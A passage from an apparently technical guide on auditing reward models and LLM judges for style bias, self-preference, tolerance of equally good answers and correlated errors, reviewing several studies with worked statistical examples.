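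*Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses a similar subtraction to test whether LLM judges favour their own answers. It takes the judge's score for its own answers and subtracts a "gold judgment" of the same answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reproduced this work in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, using majority votes by three other language models as the gold judgments. If those models are biased towards the same formatting as the judge, subtracting their verdicts hides the bias.

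#### Verified correctness

Maths and code allow a stricter control because a program can check the answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven LLM judges compare their own answers with those of seven other language models on maths, factual knowledge and code. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The researchers then looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

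Two reasonable measures of Qwen2.5-72B's bias on the maths problems seem to conflict. When it preferred its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. For example, out of 1,000 pairs with exactly one right answer, the model's own answer might be right in 960 and wrong in 40. If it preferred its own answer in 950 of the first group and 34 of the second, that answer would be right in 950 of 984 cases, or 96.5%, even though the model preferred its own wrong answers 85% of the time.

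An auditor of a reward model should therefore report accuracy separately for pairs where the favoured writer is right and pairs where that writer is wrong. Pairs in which both answers are correct are also useful for a style audit, because style may decide the verdict. Chen and colleagues excluded these pairs from their accuracy measure for that reason. However, the preference can still reflect quality, since one answer may explain the method better.

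#### Matched subsets

Even the 86% isn't conclusive evidence that a judge favours its own writing, because a judge that fails to solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg and colleagues controlled for this by finding another model that had failed the same problem. The judge compared its own wrong answer with a correct reference, then the other model's wrong answer with the same reference. For open-ended tasks, "wrong" meant worse than the reference according to the gold labels.

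The table gives the average probability that the judge assigned to the wrong or worse answer. The third column is the second column minus the difference the researchers report.

| Judge and task | Own answer | Another model's answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU knowledge questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 problems | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
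| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 problems | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

All four judges seem to give their own bad answers a lot of undeserved credit without the control, but adding it shows that two of them gave other models' bad answers even more. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the baseline. Qwen models still favoured their own answers fairly consistently, although the MATH500 figure for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 problems.

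The answers are matched on outcome, so two wrong answers may be wrong in different ways, and one may be much closer to the truth. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pairs with the same wrong answer and found consistent results, though with more uncertainty. Their control is also weaker for translation and general helpfulness, where language models supplied the labels.

The same idea works for any writer and any scorer. An auditor can test whether a reward model favours A's style by comparing A's and C's scores on problems that both solved correctly, then on problems that both got wrong.

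Matching on human ratings is less reliable. Suppose A's responses have an average true quality of 4 and C's an average of 3, and half the variance in each writer's ratings is noise. Among responses rated 3.5, A's have an expected quality of 3.75, because noise lowered some of their ratings, and C's have an expected quality of 3.25. A's responses are still half a point better on average, so an auditor would wrongly find style bias in a scorer that correctly prefers them. Averaging several ratings per response shrinks this error.

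### Resemblance to one language model's writing

Comparing writers requires knowing who wrote each response. Fein and colleagues instead measured how typical a response is of one language model, whoever wrote it. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and it generally assigns higher probabilities to text that resembles its own output. The measure starts from the logarithm of that probability, given the prompt x, and divides it by the length of the response y:

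s_m(x,y) = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y)

Length is measured in bytes because language models split text into different tokens. Dividing by length keeps long responses from looking atypical just because they contain more words.

This number alone is high for any predictable text, including stock phrases that every language model would produce. The researchers therefore subtracted the median value for the other models in a panel:

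Δs_m(x,y) = s_m(x,y) − median of s_p(x,y) over the other models p

If Qwen2.5-7B gives a response a log-probability of −0.40 per byte and the median of the other models in the panel is −0.52, the difference is +0.12, so the response is more typical of Qwen2.5-7B than of the other models. A string of clichés might get −0.20 from Qwen2.5-7B and from the rest of the panel, for a difference of zero. Model-style sensitivity is the rank correlation between this difference and the reward model's scores.

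The panel had ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The 4,800 responses came from 24 models that had answered real users' prompts. Each of the 2,400 prompts had two responses, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. For each reward model, the table shows the average absolute value of the ten correlations and the individual correlations for five of the language models.

| Reward model | Average size | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
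|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.16 | −0.23 |

All five reward models gave higher scores to responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B. DeBERTa also gave higher scores to responses typical of the older Llama-2-7B, but the three Skywork models gave them lower scores. Each reward model had at least one correlation with an absolute value between 0.2 and 0.4, but only seven of the fifty correlations reached 0.2.

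### How much a correlation of 0.1 can show

Squaring a correlation gives a rough measure of how much variation two quantities share. Fein and colleagues point out that, by this measure, a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to about 1% of the variance in score ranks, and correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 correspond to 4% to 16%. The largest correlation they found, 0.37, corresponds to about 14%. With 4,800 responses, even a correlation of 0.04 can be statistically significant, so statistical significance doesn't indicate that a correlation is large.

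The average of 1% describes one language model at a time, so it isn't the total effect of style. Preferences for several models' styles can add up. The panel also leaves out models from OpenAI and Anthropic, because the researchers couldn't obtain the necessary probabilities. However, the ten correlations aren't independent. Each measure is relative to the rest of the panel, so text that is unusually typical of one model tends to look less typical of others.

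Another difficulty is that the calculation pools responses to all the prompts. For ordinary correlations, the pooled value combines a correlation between prompt means and a correlation within prompts:

pooled = between × √(S_r × S_s) + within × √((1 − S_r) × (1 − S_s))

Here S_r is the between-prompt share for the scores and S_s is the same share for the style measure. Suppose the shares are 0.55 and 0.50. A reward model with a correlation of 0.2 within prompts and none between prompt means would have a pooled correlation of 0.09. A model with those two correlations swapped would have a pooled correlation of 0.10. The first model gives a style higher scores among responses to the same prompt, while the second might only be scoring maths answers higher than stories, in a dataset where maths answers happen to be typical of Qwen2.5-7B.

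Fein and colleagues found a gap of this kind for length. A correction designed for pooled data cut the average size of the pooled correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the average size went from about 0.10 to 0.116. They did not report within-prompt correlations for model-style sensitivity, so the 0.1 could overstate or understate the effect on best-of-n selection.

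Quality is the remaining problem, because a model's likelihoods depend on content as well as style. A language model that is good at maths will tend to assign a correct solution a higher likelihood than a weaker model does, so a response can count as typical of Qwen2.5-7B because it is correct. Fein and colleagues checked that the correlations remained significant with other units of length, with the mean instead of the median, and with different panels, including one without Qwen2.5-7B. These checks show that the result doesn't depend on one way of calculating it, but they don't control for quality.

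As a simple first control, the auditor could use the dataset's existing labels to calculate the correlation separately among chosen responses and among rejected ones. If reward models score text typical of Qwen2.5-7B higher only because it is better, the correlation should shrink within each group. Subtracting each prompt's mean from both the score and the style measure would remove differences between prompts. A stronger test would use maths problems with several verified solutions each. Quality would be a much less likely explanation for a within-prompt correlation among correct solutions, though some could still be clearer than others.

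### Whether reward models favour their own base model

A reward model might also favour text from the language model it was built on. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RewardBench 2* by collecting responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. They grouped reward models by base model (Tulu, Llama or Qwen) and had all of them score the same responses. They converted the scores for each prompt to ranks before averaging because reward models use different scales.

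An auditor can compare groups of reward models even though the eight models' responses differ in quality. If Llama-based reward models rank Llama's responses second on average and Qwen-based ones rank the same responses third, the quality of those responses can't explain the difference, because both groups score the same text. Quality still affects every ranking, but it cancels when the auditor compares the two groups.

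Each group of reward models ranked responses from its own base model, or from the same model family, slightly higher than the other groups did. Malik and colleagues call this a lean, and it remained when they separated the reward models by training data. Training data also affected the rankings. Reward models trained on preference data that included Tulu's responses ranked Tulu higher than those trained on Skywork's data did.

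The comparison controls for the quality of the responses, but not for how accurately each reward model assesses it. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were particularly good at judging maths. Such a model could rank Qwen's maths answers higher because it detects that they are correct. Repeating the comparison on responses with verified answers would help rule this out.

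*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, and traces them to the probabilities that the base models assign to words. The differences appeared again when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled the source and amount of training data. The paper studies values rather than style, but preferences for familiar phrasing could pass from base model to reward model in the same way.

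The three Skywork reward models tested by Fein and colleagues share a training pipeline but have different base models, so their correlations allow a further check on whether a reward model leans towards its base model's style. The one built on Llama has a correlation of 0.19 with the style of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.17 and 0.10 for the two built on Qwen3. That fits such a lean, though the gap between 0.19 and 0.17 is within the margin of error. The results for Qwen3-8B don't fit it, because the reward model built on Qwen3-8B has a correlation of only 0.06 with its style, slightly below the 0.08 of the Llama-based one. All three have their strongest correlation with the style of Qwen2.5-7B, which is the base model of none of them, so a developer can't infer from the base model whose writing a reward model favours and has to test it on writing from several models.

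## Testing whether a scorer accepts different good answers

Many requests have several good answers, and a scorer that gives a high score to only one of them has a preference that the prompt doesn't justify. A tolerant scorer gives different good answers similar scores, and scores all of them above bad answers.

This definition needs both parts. A scorer that returned 3.0 for every text would score all good answers equally, but it would be insensitive rather than tolerant because bad answers would get 3.0 too. Tolerance is also desirable only when the prompt leaves the choice open. In *RMGAP*, each prompt suits one of the four responses, so a scorer should tell them apart.

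### The Ties test

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, a scorer has to pick the one correct response out of four. The sixth, called Ties, has 102 questions with several correct answers each, such as "Name a color of the rainbow," which has seven. Malik and colleagues wrote these questions by hand, with help from AI models.

The test sets two conditions for each question:

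lowest correct score > highest wrong score

lowest correct score − highest wrong score > highest correct score − lowest correct score

The first condition requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one. The second requires the score gap between correct and wrong answers to exceed the spread among correct answers. The Ties score is a weighted combination of results on the two conditions.

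Here is how three imaginary scorers would do on the rainbow question:

| | Tolerant scorer | Intolerant scorer | Insensitive scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (correct) | 5.2 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Green (correct) | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Indigo (correct) | 4.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Spread among correct answers | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Gap between correct and wrong | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
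| All correct answers above the wrong one? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gap larger than spread? | Yes | No | No |

The tolerant and intolerant scorers would both get 100% on a benchmark that only compared correct answers with wrong ones. But if their scores are Bradley-Terry scores, the intolerant scorer predicts a 98% chance that people prefer "red" to "indigo" and only a 73% chance that they prefer "indigo" to "brown". The tolerant scorer predicts 60% and 94% for the same two comparisons.

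Best-of-n selection would return "red" with either scorer, but the spread matters when answers also differ in other ways. If "indigo" came with a helpful explanation worth one point, it would outscore a bare "red" with the tolerant scorer (5.8 to 5.2) but not with the intolerant one (4.0 to 7.0). The spread also matters in reinforcement learning, where the size of a score difference affects how strongly the policy changes.

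Neither condition depends on the scale of the scores or on a prompt offset, so a scorer can't pass by using small numbers. Dividing all the intolerant scorer's scores by 100 would cut its spread to 0.04, but it would also cut the gap to 0.01, and the scorer would still fail.

An auditor can apply the same conditions to style by writing one correct answer and one wrong answer, each in several styles. The imaginary reward model in the RM-Bench example gave 0.3 points for correctness and 0.2 for detail, so it would score the correct answer 0.3 in a concise version and 0.5 in a detailed one, and the wrong answer 0 and 0.2. Its accuracy is perfect because every correct version outscores every wrong one. But it fails the second condition, because style changes the correct answer's score by 0.2, while the lowest-scoring correct version beats the highest-scoring wrong version by only 0.1.

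Questions with more correct answers are harder to pass. If the scores of correct answers are normally distributed around the same mean with a standard deviation of 1, the highest and lowest will be about 1.1 points apart on average with two answers and 2.7 with seven. Auditors who write their own questions should therefore use the same number of answers for every question, or at least compare scorers on the same questions and answers.

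### Scores on the Ties test

The table gives some of the scores that Malik and colleagues published with the benchmark in 2025, so it includes no scorer released later.

| Scorer | Type | Ties | Average of six domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-Llama3.1-70B | LLM judge | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 86.2 | 76.5 |
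| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 72.9 | 78.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The Skywork model with the highest average ranked tenth on Ties among the 21 leading scorers in the paper's ranking. Differences of a few points mean little, though, because the test has only 102 questions. If the Ties score were the percentage of questions passed, a score of 80 would have a margin of error of about eight points.

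INF-ORM did well on Ties, but its accuracy on RM-Bench varied by about 40 points depending on style. Ties answers such as "red" and "green" differ in content but hardly at all in style, so a high Ties score is not evidence that a reward model ignores formatting.

LLM judges have an advantage on the second condition. When Malik and colleagues had them rate answers one at a time from 1 to 10, they often gave several candidates the same rating. A judge that rates every correct answer 10 and every wrong answer 2 has no spread among the correct answers, so it passes easily. The same coarse ratings would be a drawback when one good answer was slightly better than another.

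Training data can affect tolerance as much as model size does. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two preference collections, one from the Tulu project and one from Skywork. The best model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 62.4 on Ties with the Tulu data, 56.0 with the Skywork data and 87.6 with both. A reward model built on a Llama model ten times as large scored only slightly higher, at 88.3. But combining the collections helped other base models much less. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were 69.1 with the Tulu data, 71.1 with the Skywork data and 76.4 with both.

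Malik and colleagues also report that Ties scores predict the results of best-of-n selection less well than scores in most other domains do. They point out that none of the tasks in this comparison tests tolerance. A maths task, for example, counts any correct solution as a success, so it doesn't matter which correct solution the scorer prefers.

### Open-ended answers that people rate equally

The Ties test needs questions whose correct answers someone can list. Nobody can list all the good metaphors about time, so an auditor has to ask people which answers are equally good. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected unusually detailed data of this kind for *Artificial Hivemind*. They gathered 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, then chose 50 prompts and 15 responses to each. Twenty-five people rated the quality of each response from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings.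 The dataset also includes 12,500 comparisons, with 25 people judging each of ten pairs of responses per prompt.

The researchers checked how well these judgements correlated with the scores of six reward models and four LLM judges, including GPT-4o. They also tested 56 language models, scoring each response by the probability the model assigned to it.

They then repeated the calculation on responses of similar quality. For the individual ratings, they removed responses with unusually high or low average ratings, using cut-offs based on the range that holds the middle half of the ratings. If that range ran from 3.2 to 4.0, the strictest filter would keep averages between 2.8 and 4.4. For the pairs, they ranked each pair by how many people had called its two responses similar in quality, and kept the top 60% to 95%.

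Another set of subsets contained the responses people disagreed about most. The researchers measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, which is zero when all 25 people give the same rating and highest when the ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5.

Correlations with people's judgements fell substantially in both kinds of subset for reward models, LLM judges and language models. For example, Gemma 2 9B's probabilities had a correlation of 0.35 across all 750 responses, but 0.16 or lower in each of the subsets with the most disagreement. Jiang and colleagues conclude that scorers are poorly calibrated when several answers are about equally good. They argue that reward models give such answers different scores and so overvalue some of them.

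The drop in correlation is weak evidence for this, because correlation falls whenever the range of quality narrows. Suppose a scorer's correlation with people is r, and a subset keeps a fraction f of the variance in people's ratings. If the scorer's errors are as large as before, the new correlation is

r√f / √(r²f + 1 − r²)

With r = 0.5 and f = 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.28, even though the scorer's accuracy hasn't changed. Noise in the ratings lowers the correlation further. If individual ratings of a response have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2, which is large compared with the differences among responses of nearly equal quality.

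Correlation also doesn't measure tolerance. A perfectly tolerant scorer would give equally good responses almost the same score, and the little variation left would be unrelated to the small differences in people's average ratings, so its correlation would be close to zero. An intolerant scorer that strongly favoured some responses at random would also have a correlation close to zero.

Selecting the responses with the most disagreement narrows the range of average ratings again. On a five-point scale, entropy is highest when the ratings are spread evenly, which gives an average of 3, so high-entropy responses tend to have averages near the middle. The smallest subset also has only 15 responses, so a scorer unrelated to the ratings could easily show a correlation anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 by chance.

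Entropy also ignores how far apart the ratings are. If half the raters give a response 2 and half give it 5, the entropy is about 1 bit. If a third each give it 2, 3 and 4, the entropy is about 1.6 bits, although that audience is much less divided. For pairs, Jiang and colleagues used a different measure:

disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular response + half the ties) / all votes

With 25 people, the disagreement is 0.5 both when each response gets ten votes and five people call a tie, and when all 25 call a tie. The measure therefore can't distinguish a divided audience from an indifferent one. This may matter to a developer because either response will do if everyone is indifferent, but a divided audience might be better served by a scorer that takes into account who is asking.

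An auditor could use the same data for a more direct test. For pairs of responses to the same prompt, the auditor would compare the average size of the reward model's score difference when people rated the two as equal and when they clearly preferred one. If the average were 1.5 points for the clear pairs, an average of 0.3 for the equal pairs would indicate that the scorer accepts different good answers, while 1.4 would indicate that it doesn't. The auditor also needs to check how often the scorer gives the preferred response the higher score in the clear pairs, because a large difference could favor the wrong response. An LLM judge's scores can vary between runs, so the auditor should average several scores for each response.

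### What the re-evaluation of *Artificial Hivemind* covers

*Artificial Hivemind* is known less for its results on scorers than for its claim that a language model repeats itself on open-ended prompts and that different models produce strikingly similar responses. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) tested three parts of that claim.

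One is the paper's best-known example, in which responses to a request for a metaphor about time form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new responses from 15 models and had a language model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. In 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected and shared, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving, which was not the second most common comparison. In both sets, the responses concentrate around one idea, with many rare alternatives.

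The baseline for similarity is also disputed. Jiang and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to measure how similar two responses were, and treated a similarity above 0.8 as high. Their baseline was responses to different prompts, which typically have a similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this baseline is too low, since any two responses to the same prompt share a topic. When they compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The original paper's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

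The re-evaluation also challenges the conclusion that the remedy has to come from training. Rewording the prompt alone raised several measures of diversity, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly and the researchers did not test whether quality declined. Another version of *Artificial Hivemind* claims only that training is part of the solution.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not test the results on reward models and LLM judges, so their re-evaluation neither supports nor weakens those results. The objections about narrowed ranges apply to those results separately.

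The work on similarity is still useful for building a tolerance test, which needs good answers that really differ. Labelling the idea in each response is a safer way to select them than setting a threshold on embedding similarity. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor can have a similarity above 0.8, so a threshold would discard some pairs with different ideas. With labels, an auditor interested in style can choose responses that express the same idea in different styles, and test different ideas separately.

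### Whether scorers can recognise better writing

A tolerant scorer must also rate a worse answer lower, even if that answer contains no error. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench to test this on creative writing. The benchmark has 1,800 pairs of responses, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, across eight genres, including fiction, poetry and advertising copy.

Twenty language models wrote five responses to each prompt. An automated filter removed responses with factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or clear violations of the prompt. Trained annotators then rated the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative enough to publish and 2 meant competent but predictable. A pair of responses entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

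| Reward model | Writes out reasoning first | English accuracy | Chinese accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

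The paper's abstract contrasts 52.7% accuracy for standard reward models with 81.8% for reward models that reason before scoring. The 52.7% is an average over four models and two languages, but the 81.8% is the best single result. Averaged the same way, the three reasoning models score 64.6%. They are better as a group, but the reasoning model RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B did worse than the standard model RM-Mistral-7B in both languages. Reasoning alone can't explain the higher accuracy, since the two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models are 25 points apart in English. Fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9%, even though they were instructed to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance.

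In the paper's results, AceMath and the Skywork Gemma model have identical English accuracy in seven of the eight genres, which may be a copying error. Leaving out either model's figure would raise the average for standard reward models only to 53.5%.

The paper also stresses that individual models' accuracy varies widely between genres, from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both figures come from Chinese poetry, and they match two and nine correct choices out of eleven. Nearly all the other accuracies for that genre are also multiples of one eleventh. If the genre has only eleven pairs, chance could explain much of the variation.

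The pairs are also less closely matched on length than the paper's term "length-matched" suggests. In English, the standard deviation of length is 1,801.9 for preferred responses and 593.4 for rejected ones. Even if longer preferred responses were always paired with longer rejected ones, the length difference within pairs would have a standard deviation of at least 1,208. A scorer's preference for longer or shorter responses could therefore still affect its accuracy.

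A reward model that gave both responses nearly the same score would get about half the pairs right here, but so would a model that strongly favoured one response in every pair for reasons unrelated to quality. Accuracy near 50% therefore doesn't show that a model is tolerant. Only the size of the score differences would tell the two cases apart.

A reward model might also score 50% because it applies a different standard. The annotators' scale explicitly values originality, and the typical English pair has one response rated 3 and one rated 2. Someone who wanted a conventional advert might prefer the competent but predictable response.

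### Why equally good answers get different scores

A scorer may favour one of two good answers too strongly because it was trained on only one person's choice between them. Suppose 25 people compare two good answers and split 13 to 12. The best Bradley-Terry fit to all 25 choices would give the more popular answer a lead of log(13/12), or about 0.08 points. But many datasets keep only one choice per pair, and the loss for that pair keeps falling as the chosen answer's lead grows. Similar pairs with the opposite choice will limit the lead only if the network learns what the pairs have in common instead of memorising each one.

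Results from Malik and colleagues fit this explanation only partly. They trained one base model on one set of preference data, varying the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, and the number of passes through the data. At the highest learning rate, the Ties score fell from 40.3 after one pass to 31.1 after three, as expected from memorisation. But the average over all six domains also fell, from 55.6 to 49.8, so the training may instead have damaged the model overall. At a lower rate, more passes raised the Ties score from 51.7 to 58.2.

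A second possible cause lies in the annotators. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in their 2025 paper *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people systematically prefer text that feels familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like things more when they have met them before or can process them easily. The paper represents the effect as a bonus for probable text:

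r(x,y) = true quality + α × log P(y | x) + prompt offset

P(y | x) is the probability that a language model assigns to the response before any preference training, and α is the strength of the bias. To check that α is positive, the paper used pairs of responses from HelpSteer with equal correctness ratings. People still tended to rate the more probable response as more helpful.

The time metaphors give a rough idea of how much such a bonus could matter. In the new responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, rivers appeared 604 times and glaciers 22 times, a ratio of about 27 to 1. If a river metaphor were 27 times as probable as an equally good glacier metaphor and α were 0.5, the river would score 0.5 × log(27), or about 1.6 points, higher, giving a predicted 84% chance that people prefer it. Even if the reward model otherwise judged quality perfectly, the bonus would make it score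 equally good answers differently. It would also lower accuracy on WritingPreferenceBench, where the rejected response is often the more predictable one.

The measure of model-style sensitivity would miss a general preference for familiar text, because it cancels out whatever is probable under all the language models. An auditor can test for that preference by taking pairs of responses that people rated as equally good and checking whether the more probable one usually gets the higher score. The responses in each pair should have similar lengths, because every extra word lowers a text's total probability.

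The meaning of a positive result depends on how people rate the same metaphors. If people rate two metaphors equally but a reward model regularly scores the familiar one higher, the model's preference is either new or an exaggeration of one in its training data. If people also rate the familiar metaphor higher, the model may only be reproducing their taste. That is an error under the context standard when the prompt asks for something original, but not under the user standard.

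## Interpreting agreement across generating models and across scorers

Researchers use "cross-model consistency" for two different findings. In the first, one scorer rates answers by several generating models, and the same prompts get high scores whichever model wrote the answers. In the second, several scorers rate the same answers and rank them similarly. Style bias can produce either finding, for different reasons.

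### One scorer and several generating models

To measure consistency across generating models, the auditor makes a table of scores with a row for each prompt and a column for each generating model, then averages the correlations between every pair of columns. A high average means that the models' answers tend to score well on the same prompts.

High correlations between columns don't show that scores depend on content, because a correlation ignores differences between the columns' averages. People draw that conclusion because a scorer that responded to the author's style should give different scores when the author changes. In the worked example with writers A, B and C, the first scorer does give different scores, with A leading C by two points on every prompt, yet every pair of its columns correlates at +1. The second scorer, which favours no writer on average, has a mean correlation of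 only 0.74.

The variance components show why. The expected correlation between two generating models' columns is

consistency = prompt variance / (prompt variance + interaction variance + noise variance)

Writer variance does not appear in this formula, so consistency can be high even when the writer strongly affects the score. For example, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* attributes 36.43% of the variance in output quality to the prompt, 40.94% to the choice of model, and 10.56% to repeated sampling. If the remaining 12.07% is interaction between prompt and model, two models' scores would correlate at 36.43/59.06, or 0.62, even though the choice of model was the largest source of variance. An auditor should therefore report the column averages next to the correlation.

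Some studies measure consistency by how little scores vary across generating models, but low variation doesn't always mean the models performed equally well. *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (2026) compared several ways of writing prompts across three generating models. In Chinese and Japanese, unstructured prompts led to the smallest differences between the models' scores. The paper calls this an artefact, because the prompts set no constraints that an output could violate, so nearly everything scored high. In Chinese, the standard deviation across models was 0.160 for the overall score but 0.655 for a separate measure of how well outputs matched the intended goal.

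### Two other reasons for consistent prompt scores

Equal column averages would rule out an overall preference for one author, but a prompt offset could still create the consistency. For example, adding ten points to every answer to prompt 3 raises the second scorer's mean correlation from 0.74 to 0.99 without changing its preferences among the answers to each prompt.

Generating models that write alike could have the same effect. Suppose a scorer gives two points for a numbered list and ignores everything else. If all the generating models use lists for recipes and packing advice but not for condolence letters, their columns will be identical and the consistency will be perfect, even though the scorer responded only to style. To detect this, the auditor would have to collect recipes written as prose and letters written as lists, then check whether the recipe prompts still score higher.

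Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide some evidence that consistent prompt scores reflect quality. They predicted each response's score from its own human rating and the rating of another response to the same prompt. Where average ratings differed between prompts, a higher rating for the other response went with a higher score in every reward model they tested, even after accounting for the response's own rating. Prompts with high scores tend to have answers that people rate highly. This doesn't rule out a style preference in the scores, since the human raters may also prefer lists.

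They also found that the results depend somewhat on which model writes the answers used to estimate a prompt's level. In their centering experiment, each prompt had twelve reference answers, six from a Qwen model and six from a Llama model. Using only the Qwen answers lowered the mean rating of the selected responses by a further 0.026 to 0.092 points, while using only the Llama answers changed it by −0.035 to +0.044. Some of this may come from averaging six answers instead of twelve. But a prompt's mean score clearly depends on which models wrote the answers as well as on the prompt, so an auditor should repeat the calculation with answers from different models.

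### How a shared bias raises agreement between scorers

When several scorers rate the same answers, agreement between them seems to support all of them, as it would with independent witnesses. The calculation below shows what happens if they share a preference for a style. Within each prompt, each scorer's score is

score = quality + style preference + noise

Quality has a variance of 1, the style preference has a variance of 2, and each scorer's own noise has a variance of 1. The three parts are uncorrelated, so each score has a variance of 4. Two scorers' scores both include quality and the style preference, so their covariance is 1 + 2 = 3 and their correlation is 3/4, or 0.75. Only the quality part of a score varies with true quality, so the covariance between the score and true quality is 1 and the correlation is 1/√(4 × 1), or 0.5.

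The table compares this case with two others. In one, neither scorer has a style preference. In the other, the scorers have equally strong but opposite preferences; for example, one favours long answers and the other favours short ones.

| | Same style preference | No style preference | Opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two scorers | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Correlation of each scorer with quality | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
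| Correlation of their average with quality | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The two scorers with the same bias agree most, and their average is the least accurate. The scorers with opposite biases are just as inaccurate individually, but averaging cancels their biases. Opposite biases occurred in the length tests by Fein and colleagues, where padding a correct solution raised the DeBERTa model's accuracy and lowered that of the four newer reward models.

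Averaging more scorers doesn't remove a style preference they all share. The average of ten such scorers correlates with quality at 0.57, and adding more cannot raise the correlation above 0.58. Without the style preference, the average of ten would correlate with quality at 0.95.

Agreement between scorers sets an upper limit on their accuracy. If two scorers are equally noisy, their noise is independent, and they correlate at 0.75, neither can correlate with quality at more than √0.75, or about 0.87. They reach that limit only if quality is all they have in common, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether it is.

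### Shared errors among language models

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which had 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

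Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An auditor can't assume that two scorers are independent just because different companies sell them.

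Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. A third dataset is closer to what scorers do. Twenty language models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers subtracted a human rating from each model's rating to get its error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because an unusually harsh or generous one shifts every model's apparent error in the same direction.

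Shared errors also distort evaluations. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the scores overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the same company, because wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the key.

For LLM judges, researchers have expressed the cost of shared errors as an effective number of judges. With n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

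effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

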